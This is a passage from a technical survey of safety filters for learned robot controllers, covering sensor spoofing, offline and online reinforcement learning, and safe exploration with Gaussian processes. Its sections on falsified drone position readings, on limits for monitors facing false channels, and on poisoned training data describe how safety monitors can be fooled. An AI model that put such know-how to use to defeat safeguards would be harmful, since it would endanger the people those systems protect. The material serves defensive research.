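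The artificial pancreas of Phan and colleagues has a similar problem. If the patient's blood sugar is already too high, switching off the pump makes it worse. A filter that guarded against both high and low blood sugar would need a fallback that can also deliver insulin. A machine that hands control to a person still needs a fallback to keep it safe until the person is ready.

### Falsified readings

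Random errors usually have a typical size, which engineers can measure and allow for. An attacker can choose whatever error does the most damage. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, demonstrated this on a real drone that had to stay within 3 m of the centre of a square area in each direction. They falsified one of its position readings while an ordinary barrier filter was running:

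| Falsified reading | Did the drone leave the area? |
|---|---|
| Always 2.5 m | Yes |
| A quarter of the true position | Yes |
| True position plus 1.5 m | Yes |
| True position plus random noise | No |

A larger margin could compensate for the fixed shift of 1.5 m, but it would take up half the distance from the centre to the boundary. In a simulation with a larger area and a shift of only 0.5 m, the existing margin was enough. But when the drone's position reading is a quarter of the true value, the drone is 12 m from the centre by the time the reading reaches 3 m. If the reading never changes, no margin will work reliably unless it is large enough to prevent the drone from flying at all.

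Tan and colleagues designed their filter for a drone on which an attacker may have changed any one of eight measurements, two each of position and speed in each of two directions. The filter leaves out each measurement in turn, uses the drone's recent movements to calculate where the drone could be if the other seven were correct, and discards any result that contradicts the model. It then allows only actions that are safe for every remaining possibility, so it does not need to identify the false measurement. For example, if the drone could be either 1 m or 2.5 m from the centre, it may fly outwards only as far as would be safe from 2.5 m.

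With this filter, the drone returned to the permitted area and continued its route under all the attacks that had taken it outside. But the test was easier than a real attack because the second set of measurements was an exact copy of the first rather than the output of separate sensors. The proof also assumes that a safe action always exists. When the filter found none, it commanded the drone to stop in the air.

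A monitor can tolerate only a limited number of false readings. If two distance sensors disagree, it cannot tell which is wrong, but if there are three and at most one is false, the two correct ones agree. In general, tolerating q false readings of a single quantity requires at least 2q + 1 sensors. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves a similar condition for monitors of changing systems, with mobile phone networks as the example. Without measurement noise, the safety guarantee survives q false channels exactly when the remaining channels would still determine the quantity that matters for safety after any 2q were removed. If this condition fails, an attacker can make a safe and an unsafe situation produce identical readings, and no monitor that relies on those readings can tell the two situations apart, however much data or computing power it has.

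A few trustworthy sensors can greatly increase the number of false channels a monitor can tolerate. In Al-Eryani's example network, increasing the number of counters that an attacker could not influence to three raised that limit from two to six. Those three counters alone were enough to work out the network's state. However, an error of a fraction of a percent in the model could change the calculated limit by a factor of three.

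A filter can protect safety by considering every plausible state, but an attacker can then force the machine into its fallback by making a dangerous state look plausible. The fallback may be only a nuisance for a rover, but it could cause an accident for a car in fast traffic.

Attacks on the learned controller alone are much less serious, because the filter is designed for a controller that may propose any action. Damare and colleagues attacked a neural network that controlled the voltage in a simulated local power grid, and their filter maintained safety. The same reasoning applies to a controller corrupted by poisoned training data, as long as the attack does not also reach the monitor.

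### Faults that the filter and the learner share

A filter is most useful if it works when the learned controller fails. Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action in one out of 1,000 situations, and the monitor misses danger in one out of 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide in about one in a million situations. If half of each component's failures come from the same blinded camera, they coincide in about one in 2,000.

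For example, if the drone's navigation controller uses the same falsified position as the filter, both register a distance of only 0.7 m when the drone is 2.8 m from the centre. The controller keeps flying the drone outwards to reach its target, and the filter does not stop it because the falsified position appears safe.

Two programs written separately can still fail together. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) cites experiments in which independently developed versions of a program did so more often than independence would predict. Separate sensors are a stronger defence than separate programs, especially if the sensors work in different ways. For example, fog that blinds two cameras may leave a radar unaffected. A monitor that relies entirely on the learned controller's own reports has no independent information, and Al-Eryani finds that it cannot tolerate even one false channel.

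Gao and colleagues warn that a shared processor, memory or power supply can disable the learned controller and its safeguard at the same time. A large neural network might use so much memory bandwidth that the monitor misses its deadline. Engineers can reserve bandwidth for the monitor or run it on a separate controller. Nesti and colleagues isolated the neural network and the monitor on one chip. This protects the monitor from software faults in the network, but not from a failure of the chip's power supply or a wrong angle reading that both systems use.

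## What is gained and lost by learning online instead of offline?

A safety filter can block a dangerous action, but the learned controller determines how often the filter has to intervene and what happens around hazards the filter does not check for. Both depend on the data the controller learns from and on whether it keeps learning while people rely on it.

### Why untried actions look too good

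Offline reinforcement learning starts from a file of recorded steps. Each step contains a state x, the action u taken there, the reward r and the next state x′. The learner cannot try anything itself. A common method trains a critic Q(x, u), which here estimates future reward instead of safety, towards the target

y = r + γ max_u′ Q(x′, u′).

The maximum covers every possible action in x′, including actions that were never tried there. The critic has no data on the untried actions, so its estimates of their values are unreliable, and the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth exactly 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5. That error then enters the target for the previous state. If every step adds the same error, the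 total can grow to about 150 with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

An online learner also overestimates the value of some actions, but it then takes those actions, gets poor rewards and lowers its estimates. An offline learner never gets this correction, so its policy may choose an overestimated action once it is deployed. *UBA-ORL* (2026) adds that when the policy moves away from the behaviour in the data, the targets used to train the value estimates depend on states that the data barely cover, and the estimates can diverge.

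The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

r̃(x, u) = r(x, u) − β σ(x, u).

Here σ measures the uncertainty and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the rover has to get past two obstacles and can choose between three routes. The gap between the obstacles is too narrow for it, but nobody has ever tried the gap, and the network predicts a high reward for it:

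| Route | Times in the data | Predicted reward | Uncertainty σ | With β = 0.5 | With β = 1 | With β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide detour | 400 | 6 | 0.2 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Close pass | 40 | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Gap | 0 | 11 | 5 | 8.5 | 6 | −4 |

With β = 0.5 the rover still heads for the gap. With β = 1 it chooses the close pass, and with β = 3 it takes the detour, although the close pass is better. The method also depends on a good estimate of σ. Designers often estimate it by training several networks on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ, but the predictions can be similar and still wrong. If σ for the gap were only 1, the gap would score higher than the close pass for every β.

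Other methods keep the policy close to the data. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far the policy's choices may differ from those of the policy that collected the data. It also uses implicit Q-learning, which trains only on recorded actions. Implicit Q-learning replaces the maximum over actions with an estimate V(x), and penalises V more for being too low than for being too high. If the first penalty is nine times the second, V settles near the value of the best recorded actions, and the critic never has to estimate the value of unrecorded ones.

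### Adding a cost budget

Offline safe reinforcement learning must also keep costs within a budget, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that high reward, low cost and closeness to the data are conflicting aims. If the data include unsafe runs, a policy that stays close to them can repeat their violations. But removing those runs may also remove the examples with the highest rewards.

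Many methods penalize each unit of safety cost by a weight λ. They raise λ when the policy exceeds its cost limit and lower it when the policy is below the limit. Offline, the algorithm has to estimate the policy's cost from incomplete data, so a biased estimate can move λ in the wrong direction and make the policy unsafe or far too cautious. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this separate estimate. Its method, O3SRL, repeatedly chooses among a few fixed values of λ during training, using an algorithm designed for choosing between options with uncertain outcomes.

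Researchers usually compare such methods on a benchmark called Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning (DSRL), which has 38 tasks in three simulators. A policy passes a task if its average cost is within the budget. Hu and colleagues tested their method, QPT, and eight others on all 38 tasks with a budget of 10. Chemingui and colleagues used eight of these tasks and a budget of 5. The table counts the tasks on which each method went over budget:

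| Method | All 38 tasks, budget 10 | The eight shared tasks, budget 10 | The eight shared tasks, budget 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QPT | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| O3SRL | not tested | not tested | 0 |
| BC-Safe, which imitates only runs within budget | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| FISOR, which tries to avoid all violations | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| CAPS, which switches between several policies | 13 | 2 | 2 |
| CDT, a network given a target reward and cost | 15 | 1 | 6 |

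The two teams ran separate experiments, so the last two columns are only roughly comparable, but imitating safe runs did well with the looser budget and badly with the tighter one, perhaps because fewer recorded runs stayed within the tighter budget. Some of the violations were large. BCQ-Lag, an older method that penalizes cost, exceeded the budget on 23 of the 38 tasks, and on one its cost was 57 times the budget.

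A pass is also limited evidence of safety, because it shows only that the average cost was within the budget. QPT used 99% of its budget on one task, so unless its runs all cost almost the same, some of them went over. On a simulated drone task, O3SRL's policies from three training runs used 68% of the budget on average, with a standard deviation of 118%. Costs cannot be negative, so one policy must have used about twice its budget and the other two almost nothing. *DexDICE* (2026) describes a method whose average cost was within the limit in all three simulators, although it exceeded the limit on seven of the 38 tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) states that the benchmark measures average cost per run, not safety in every state.

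Hu and colleagues also chose each method's configuration by its results in the simulator. An engineer with only a file of data could not do this. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) instead reports the final policy after a fixed amount of training, because the standard comparison assumes no access to a simulator during training. The more cautious method in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies a selection of training data where it can, and otherwise returns a conservative selection marked as uncertified.

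### What fixed data cannot test

Recorded data show what happened under the policy that collected them. To test a new policy on them, engineers can look for runs in which the old policy took the same actions the new one would have taken, but such runs are rare. If the two policies agree with probability 0.9 at each step, they agree throughout a 50-step run only about 0.5% of the time. For the rover, 50 steps is five seconds of driving, and 1,000 recorded runs of that length would contain about five useful ones. If the new policy takes an action that is not in the data, engineers cannot learn its result by reweighting the recorded runs.

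Engineers can also train a model on the data and test the policy in the model. But if nobody ever drove the rover on ice, the model's prediction of how it brakes there is a guess, and the policy may have learned to rely on the same wrong guess. Chemingui and colleagues describe estimates of a policy's cost from fixed data as highly unstable. A policy trained offline therefore still needs a test in an independent simulator or on the machine, with a filter or a person ready to intervene.

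### What happens when updates begin

Performance often falls when a policy trained offline starts learning online. The policy visits states that its data covered poorly, the critic misjudges them, and the first updates follow the critic's errors. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, separate this fall from later gains:

best score = starting score + fall + recovery.

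The starting score is the policy's score or the data's score, whichever is higher. The fall is the lowest score during training minus the starting score, and the recovery is the best score minus the lowest. Adding the fall and the recovery to the starting score gives the best score, so a policy that starts at 80, drops to 50 and climbs to 95 has 80 − 30 + 45 = 95. Its net gain of 15 points doesn't show that it dropped 30 points during training. These scores measure reward, so the fall could mean that the rover stops too often or that it hits things.

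Li and colleagues predicted that fine-tuning works best if it stays close to the starting policy when that policy outperforms the data, and keeps reusing the data when they are better. The result matched this prediction in 45 of 63 experimental settings and was the opposite in three. *FORCE* (2026) describes another remedy, a warm-up in which the robot collects a small batch of new runs with its existing policy before full online learning starts. This prepares the critic for the states the robot visits, and engineers can test the policy before it collects the data.

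The learner must also explore, which pessimism discourages. In the example of the three routes, a rover with β = 3 never discovers that the close pass is better than the detour. Reducing β lets it find out, but if β falls below 0.75, the rover will also try the gap. Whether it collides then depends on the filter.

Online learning can also erase what the controller learned offline. Many methods keep a policy close to its data by training a network to imitate recorded actions. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the original data are no longer available, for example for privacy reasons. The network then imitates the agent's own recent actions, which are much less varied, and the agent loses useful behaviour it has not needed lately. In a simulated task with two cubes, final success was 85% when the imitation training stopped as soon as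 online learning began, and 40% when it never stopped. In a ball-moving task, the figures were 71% and 19%.

In one version of the method, a frozen network proposes several actions and a critic that is still learning chooses among them. Online learning changes which proposal the agent takes, but not the range of proposals. Safety engineers can therefore study that range in advance, although a familiar action can still be dangerous in the wrong state.

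Training can also cost a network some of its ability to learn. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for this reason, starting again from random weights beat ordinary fine-tuning overall. Random weights would be a dangerous starting point on a real machine. Training a fresh network to copy the old policy first avoids that danger, and it worked even better than starting from random weights.

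Small changes can add up to a large one, which engineers call drift. Suppose the rover stops 20 cm from obstacles, and each update makes it stop 1 cm closer. A test that accepts any change of less than 2 cm from the previous version would pass every update, but after 20 updates the rover would have no clearance left. Comparing each version with a fixed standard would catch this.

Finally, anyone who can influence what an online learner experiences can influence what it learns. The false position readings that led Tan and colleagues' drone out of its permitted area would mislead an ordinary filter only while the attack lasted, but a controller that trained on them might keep making the same mistake afterwards. Offline data can be poisoned too, and although engineers have time to inspect them, they can miss an attack. *UBA-ORL* describes one that stays hidden after training until the developer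 removes the influence of some of the data in response to a deletion request. A controller therefore needs new tests even after a change that only removes data.

### Four update schedules

Designers can choose between four schedules:

| Schedule | Speed of adaptation | What engineers can test before use | How to undo a bad change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | None until the next release | The exact controller | Nothing changes in use |
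| Frozen weights, with a network that reads recent history | Seconds | The exact network, with histories that they can reproduce | Clear the history |
| Repeated rounds of collection, retraining and redeployment | One round | Every new version | Reinstall the previous version |
| Continuous updating | Minutes to hours | The first version and the update rule | Restore a saved version and remove the bad data |

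No schedule can undo an accident, so reversibility helps only if somebody notices the fault in time.

A network that reads recent history can adapt without changing its weights. Full braking on a dry floor slows the rover by 0.16 m/s in one step. If the rover slows by only 0.08 m/s, the network can infer that the floor is slippery and brake earlier next time. Engineers can test this in advance, but the network may respond badly to conditions missing from its training. QPT is a partial example. It reads recent states and actions along with a target cost, and engineers can change the cost budget without retraining it.

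*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) extends a robot policy to new tasks by letting it look up demonstrations in a shared collection. The weights stay the same, but adding a demonstration changes the robot's behaviour. Engineers should therefore test and record changes to the collection as they would software updates.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence used repeated rounds for a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe three steps:

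1. Robots attempt a task while people label each attempt as a success or failure and sometimes take control to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns from all the data so far to predict how long the task will still take, with a very low value for failure.
3. The policy trains on the same data with a label that indicates whether each action was better than expected. In use, engineers set this label to "positive".

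Amin and colleagues started each round from the original pre-trained network, not from the previous round's version, and found this useful for avoiding drift. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 attempts on four robots per round, and after two rounds the robots folded 50% more items per hour. For assembling boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round but reached twice the starting level after the second. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, learning from the robots' own experience more than doubled output and roughly halved the failure rate.

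Performance fell after the first box-assembly round. A factory that tested between rounds could have kept the old version until the new one was better. Amin and colleagues chose to update in rounds for convenience, not safety, and suggest real-time updating as future work.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) comes close to continuous updating. Up to 96 robots sent records of their attempts to a shared training system, which returned new versions of the policy while the robots kept working. The system imitated successful attempts, giving extra weight to parts that resembled the moments before a failure. People labelled the results, reset the tasks and watched for danger. With 96 robots, the success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The higher figure reflects two failures in 120 trials on robots that had not taken part in the training. One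 96-robot run took less than eight hours.

Smaller fleets did not always benefit. With eight robots, the updated policy did worse than the original on phone packing and stool assembly. With 16 robots, updating the policy more often lowered the success rate, from 86.7% with a new version every 500 training steps to 75.0% with one every 100 steps, which was below the original policy's rate.

### The case for staying offline and the case for adapting

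The strongest argument for freezing a controller is that test results then apply to the controller in use. The phone-packing robots each completed a labelled attempt about every four minutes. Showing a failure rate below one in a thousand requires 3,000 attempts without a failure, which would take 200 robot-hours, or about two hours for the whole fleet. Strictly, every new version would need the same evidence, and a system that waited for it would no longer update continuously. Investigators can also reproduce a fault in a frozen controller, whereas robots in a learning fleet may be running several versions at once. Regulators tend to prefer frozen systems.

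The strongest argument for adapting is that conditions keep changing after the controller is frozen. Once the rover's brakes have worn down, its old test results no longer describe how it behaves. Offline data also cannot show the mistakes that only the new policy makes, since a careful human driver may never enter the states where it fails. The fleet's robots succeeded at plugging in a charger and disconnecting a phone in 60% of trials before learning from their own attempts, and in 97.5% afterwards. If such failures could injure someone, leaving a known fault in place would also be dangerous.

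For most machines, repeated rounds are the best compromise, because engineers can correct observed mistakes and still test each version before release. A network that takes recent history as input can handle fast changes that engineers foresaw, such as a slippery floor. Continuous updating is worth its risks mainly when conditions change too fast for another round and in ways that training did not cover. Some methods offer safety guarantees during such updates, but an update could still make the rover drive towards stairs that its filter does not check for.

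## Can new data enlarge the safe set without an accident?

Engineers usually have to choose a filter's safe set before they know the machine well, so they choose a cautious one. Because the rover's braking performance is uncertain, its filter has to allow 0.27 m for a stop that may need only 0.2 m. Data from operation can reduce the uncertainty and justify a larger safe set. This kind of learning is riskier than improving the policy. With a sound filter, a bad policy update reduces performance, but wrongly enlarging the safe set can cause an accident because the filter then permits dangerous actions.

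### What engineers must know at the start

No method can guarantee that the first trial will be safe unless engineers already know at least one safe action. To guarantee that trials of other actions will be safe, they also need to know something about how results change from one action to the next. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that a slight change of policy can lead to drastically different behaviour in a discontinuous system, so a safe trial of one policy there would not show whether similar policies are safe.

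The usual assumption is a limit, called a Lipschitz constant, on how steeply the result can change. Suppose engineers want to adjust one controller setting, x, and each trial measures a safety margin f(x) that must not fall below zero. They know that the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of x, and a noise-free trial at x = 0 gives a margin of 1. Every setting from −0.5 to 0.5 is therefore safe, because the margin cannot fall below zero within that range. They then try x = 0.5 and measure 0.8, which extends the safe range by 0.8/2 = 0.4, to 0.9. If readings could be wrong by up to 0.1, they would first subtract 0.1 from each one, and the safe range from the trial at zero would extend only 0.45 in each direction.

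The range stops growing at the first unsafe setting. Suppose the margin reaches zero at x = 1.2, is negative up to 1.5, and is positive again beyond that, with the best setting at x = 2. At any safe x below 1.2, the margin is at most 2(1.2 − x), so a trial there certifies settings up to x + (1.2 − x) = 1.2 at most. No number of safe trials below 1.2 can certify a setting beyond the unsafe gap. Such a method can guarantee only the best setting it can reach safely from its starting point. To get to x = 2, engineers would need separate evidence that some setting beyond the gap is safe.

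### Gaussian processes

A slope limit certifies settings from one trial at a time. A Gaussian process combines all the trials. It is a probability distribution over functions, and engineers specify it mainly by choosing a kernel, a formula for how strongly the results at two settings are correlated. Given some trials, it provides a mean prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. The confidence bounds are

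μ(x) − βσ(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ μ(x) + βσ(x),

and a setting counts as safe if its lower bound is at least zero. The bounds are narrow near past trials and widen with distance from them.

With a common kernel, the correlation at distance d is c = exp(−d²/(2l²)), where the length-scale l expresses how smooth the function is. If the prediction before any trials is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a noise-free reading of 1 at x = 0 gives μ = c and σ = √(1 − c²). The single trial then certifies settings up to this distance:

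| | l = 1 | l = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| β = 4 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Doubling l doubles the certified range without any new data. The result therefore depends as much on the assumed smoothness as on the measurement.

The factor β also has to be right. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases at a single setting, but a safety guarantee needs bounds that hold at every setting and after every trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the most commonly used formula:

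β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here R describes the size of the measurement noise, γ is the most information that the trials so far could have provided, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and how irregular the function is relative to the kernel. Any error in B changes β by the same amount, so an engineer who sets B to 2 when the true norm is 10 makes β too small by 8.

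### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses these bounds to tune a system without trying an unsafe setting. In the original version, a single score measures both performance and safety, and it must never fall below a threshold h. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the lower and upper bounds, ℓ(x) and u(x), for every setting.
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if ℓ(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ h for some x already in the set, where L is the slope limit.
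3. List the safe settings that might be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
4. List the safe settings that might enlarge the set, meaning those where a result at the upper bound would certify a new setting.
5. Try the setting on either list with the widest gap between its bounds, and update the Gaussian process.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and, given enough trials, comes as close as desired to the best setting it can reach safely.

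Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) first applied the method to a real robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. A small commercial drone had to move one metre sideways, and the algorithm tuned two numbers that determine how strongly the drone reacts to its position and speed. Some of the 10,000 combinations would certainly have caused a crash. The researchers started from a stable but sluggish controller. They had to set the threshold below that controller's score, because at an equal threshold the algorithm could not have certified any neighbouring setting.

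After 30 flights of five seconds each, the drone had a fast, smooth controller, and none of the settings tested had fallen below the threshold. The first few trials stayed close to the starting point, later ones spread out to enlarge the safe set, and the last ones refined the best settings. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the most uncertain combination of settings, which makes the drone unstable.

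### Enlarging a region of attraction

SafeOpt gives each whole flight a single score, so the machine has to be reset before each trial, and the result applies to only one task. A learned model of the machine's motion is more widely useful. Berkenkamp and colleagues' 2017 method uses such a model to enlarge the region of attraction, the set of states from which a policy brings the machine back to a target state such as a balanced pendulum.

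The method certifies the region with a Lyapunov function v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. Energy is often a good choice for v. If every step from a state with v ≤ c lowers v, a machine that starts in this set of states stays in it and eventually reaches the target. A Gaussian process cannot predict the next value of v exactly, so the method requires the upper bound on that value to be lower than the present one. It checks this condition on a grid and adds a margin for the states between grid points.

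Suppose a state passes if the upper bound on v at the next step is more than 0.02 below its current value. At a state with v = 0.5, the model predicts 0.40 ± 0.05 for the next step. The upper bound is 0.45, which is below 0.48, so the state passes. At v = 0.8, the model predicts 0.70 ± 0.15. The upper bound is 0.85, which is above 0.78, so the state fails. If more data reduce the uncertainty to ± 0.06, the upper bound falls to 0.76 and the state passes. The certified region can then grow to v = 0.8, provided that every other state inside it also passes.

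The method collects data at the state and action where the model is least certain, choosing only among those whose next state will still lie in the certified region. An experimental action may briefly push the machine away from the target, because the current policy can bring it back from anywhere in the region. The method then updates the policy and the region together. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) describes an earlier method that also learned the region from experiments without leaving it.

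The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the certified region lies inside the true one and that collecting data never takes the machine out of it. After a finite number of trials, the method has also explored at least as much as an ideal learner that started from the same safe set and could predict the effect of every safe action to within a chosen accuracy. In simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum from a model with the wrong mass and no friction. The certified region grew considerably within 50 data points, and the pendulum never fell. But the researchers set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too cautious, so the guarantee holds for each state separately rather than for all states jointly. The grid also limits the method to machines with few state variables.

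### Checking learned bounds in flight

The Lyapunov method assumes its confidence bounds are correct. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) also check theirs during operation. They use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute a safe set for a drone's vertical motion, and a Gaussian process to estimate the disturbance, which is the difference between the predicted and measured acceleration. At each state, the reachability calculation allows for disturbances within the Gaussian process's 95% confidence interval.

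That calculation takes too long to repeat after every measurement. Between calculations, the filter uses the latest data to calculate the probability that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the old interval. If this probability falls below a threshold, the fallback takes over, even in the middle of the safe set. For example, a disturbance estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² gives an interval of ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to 0.8 m/s² with the same standard deviation, the probability drops from 95% to 64%.

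The fallback can still work when part of the safe set is wrong. If the disturbance bounds hold everywhere on some contour V = α of the value function, the fallback can keep the drone in the smaller set where V is at least α, even if the bounds fail outside it. The filter can therefore restrict the drone to a part of the safe set where the model is still accurate.

In one experiment, the drone began with a cautious disturbance bound of ±1.5 m/s². After ten seconds of flight, the computer calculated a new safe set from the little data it had, and this set was too large. Soon the measured disturbances approached the edge of their interval, and the filter kept the drone away from the ground. A third set, calculated from 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size, and the drone flew on without further interventions of this kind.

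In another experiment, the researchers switched on a fan that the model did not include. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but stayed out of the disturbed air when the check was on. The fan's effect grew gradually as the drone descended, which gave the filter time to react, but an abrupt change might not have. The check that ran on the drone also covers only the present state, because the version with a guarantee for the whole flight needs much more computation.

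### Exploring with a way back

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) introduces SafeMPC, a method that plans a return path before every experimental step. SafeMPC works like a robust predictive safety filter with a small safe region as its terminal set, but it uses a learned model. It surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid whose size depends on how uncertain the model is there, instead of using a fixed tube. The last ellipsoid must lie entirely inside the safe region.

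The number of planned steps T determines how far the machine can explore. In pendulum simulations, T = 1 let it go only one step outside the safe region, and T = 4 worked best. With T = 5, the ellipsoids grew so large by the end of the plan that the method was too cautious, at least until it had collected more data.

The computation is slow with a full Gaussian process, and each new data point makes it slower. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) runs SafeMPC with an approximation that needs less computation and keeps the safety guarantee. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the idea of a return path to machines that move partly at random. Its method adds a new state to the safe set only if the machine can both reach it and return from it safely.

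In all these methods, the model limits where the machine may go, which in turn determines what the model can learn. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore solves for the largest safe region and the most accurate model together.

Safe exploration is easier to guarantee if engineers already know how the machine moves and only the surroundings are unknown. In *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024) prove an upper limit on the number of measurements a robot needs to learn its safety constraint to within ε everywhere it can go and return safely. The limit grows at least as fast as 1/ε², so halving the permitted error at least quadruples it. The robot can take each measurement at any safe place where the uncertainty is at least ε, not only at the most uncertain one. This suits a car,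 which cannot jump from one place to another. The paper demonstrates the method in simulation.

### Adaptive barrier functions

If engineers know the equations of motion except for a few numbers, such as a mass or a braking strength, they do not need a Gaussian process. *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) showed how a barrier filter can keep a machine safe while updating its estimates of these numbers. The original method was very cautious because it did not let the machine approach the boundary of the safe set.

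*Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) keeps a range of possible values for an unknown parameter and narrows it with each measurement. Because the range never widens, the safe set can only grow. Suppose the rover's braking strength is between 1.2 and 1.6 m/s². A test stop gives 1.5 m/s² with an error of at most 0.1, which leaves a range of 1.4 to 1.6. A second test gives 1.55 and raises the lower end to 1.45. The filter's stopping distance falls from 0.27 m to 0.23 m after the first test and to 0.22 m after the second.

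Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, instead prepare a family of barrier functions that covers every possible model and use the current model estimate to select one. Because the estimate may be wrong, the filter also adjusts how quickly the estimate changes to preserve the safety guarantee.

### Learning needs movement

A rover that drives at constant speed collects no data about its brakes. Suppose its speed readings are accurate to within 0.01 m/s, so the difference between two readings is off by at most 0.02 m/s. Full braking for one step should slow the rover by 0.16 m/s, so the test measures braking strength to within 12.5%. A tenth of full braking should slow it by only 0.016 m/s, which is less than the possible error, so the readings would be consistent with anything from no braking to more than twice the expected strength.

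The general requirement is that inputs keep varying enough to reveal the value of every unknown parameter, which control engineers call persistence of excitation. This conflicts with a safe controller's usual aim of keeping the machine steady and far from its limits. The conflict is sharpest at the edge of the safe set, where Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the most uncertain settings for their drone usually lay. The most informative trials are therefore also those where a wrong bound does the most harm.

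SafeMPC handles the conflict by seeking out the states with the highest uncertainty, but only along plans that end in the safe region. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also collected informative data under a safety constraint. Its predictions improved without any observed violations in a simple mathematical test case and a process with three connected tanks. Its authors have not yet tested the method on hardware.

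Another approach keeps the machine safe whether or not it learns. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) proves that its filter does this without persistent excitation, and that it always permits every action a fixed robust filter would. The filter worked in simulations of cruise control, a wheeled robot and a drone flying through a narrow gate. *Uncertainty Quantification for Recursive Estimation in Adaptive Safety-Critical Control* (2023) combines shrinking parameter ranges with concurrent learning, which reuses recorded data, so data from a few vigorous manoeuvres can remain useful long after the machine's motion has settled.

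The rover can test its brakes in open space, where weak braking does no damage. Other facts are harder to learn safely. In an experiment by Fisac and colleagues, a fan affected the drone most near the floor, so measurements taken higher up would have underestimated the fan's effect.

### When the confidence bounds are wrong

Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation of SafeOpt they knew of replaced the theoretical β with a convenient number, such as 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone used 2. To find out whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function for which they knew the correct norm:

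| Choice of β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Theoretical formula with a norm of 2.5, which was too low | 1,338 |
| Theoretical formula with the correct norm | 0 |

The last two rows used δ = 0.01, which permits up to about 100 failures. The theorem is therefore sound, but in practice nobody knows the norm. Berkenkamp and colleagues argued in 2015 that engineers can usually choose cautious values for the kernel even if they cannot find the right ones. Fiedler and colleagues reply that nobody can tell which norm is cautious, because no known method derives it from ordinary engineering knowledge. A value that is much too high can also stop exploration. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of these algorithms in practice if that safety depends on a bound on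 the norm.

A wrong kernel causes a similar problem. In the earlier example with β = 2, an engineer who assumes a length-scale of 2 when the true value is 1 certifies settings twice as far away as the data justify. Schoellig and colleagues warn that a simpler model, Bayesian linear regression, also becomes overconfident if the fixed set of formulas it fits is wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues' own algorithm, LoSBO, uses the rule from the one-dimensional example, certifying settings as safe from only a slope limit and a limit on the measurement error. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a wrong kernel may slow the search but can't make it unsafe. If both limits are correct, the guarantee is absolute instead of probabilistic. LoSBO has not been proven to explore every setting within reach, though it performed well in experiments.

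*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that engineers do not know the slope or noise limits either, and that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm. Its algorithm estimates the norm from data, as *PACSBO* (2024) does, but adds a proof of safety. However, all the data must come from safe trials, and a function that is smooth inside the safe set may be much rougher outside it. Fiedler and colleagues raise this problem for estimates of the slope, and it applies to the norm as well.

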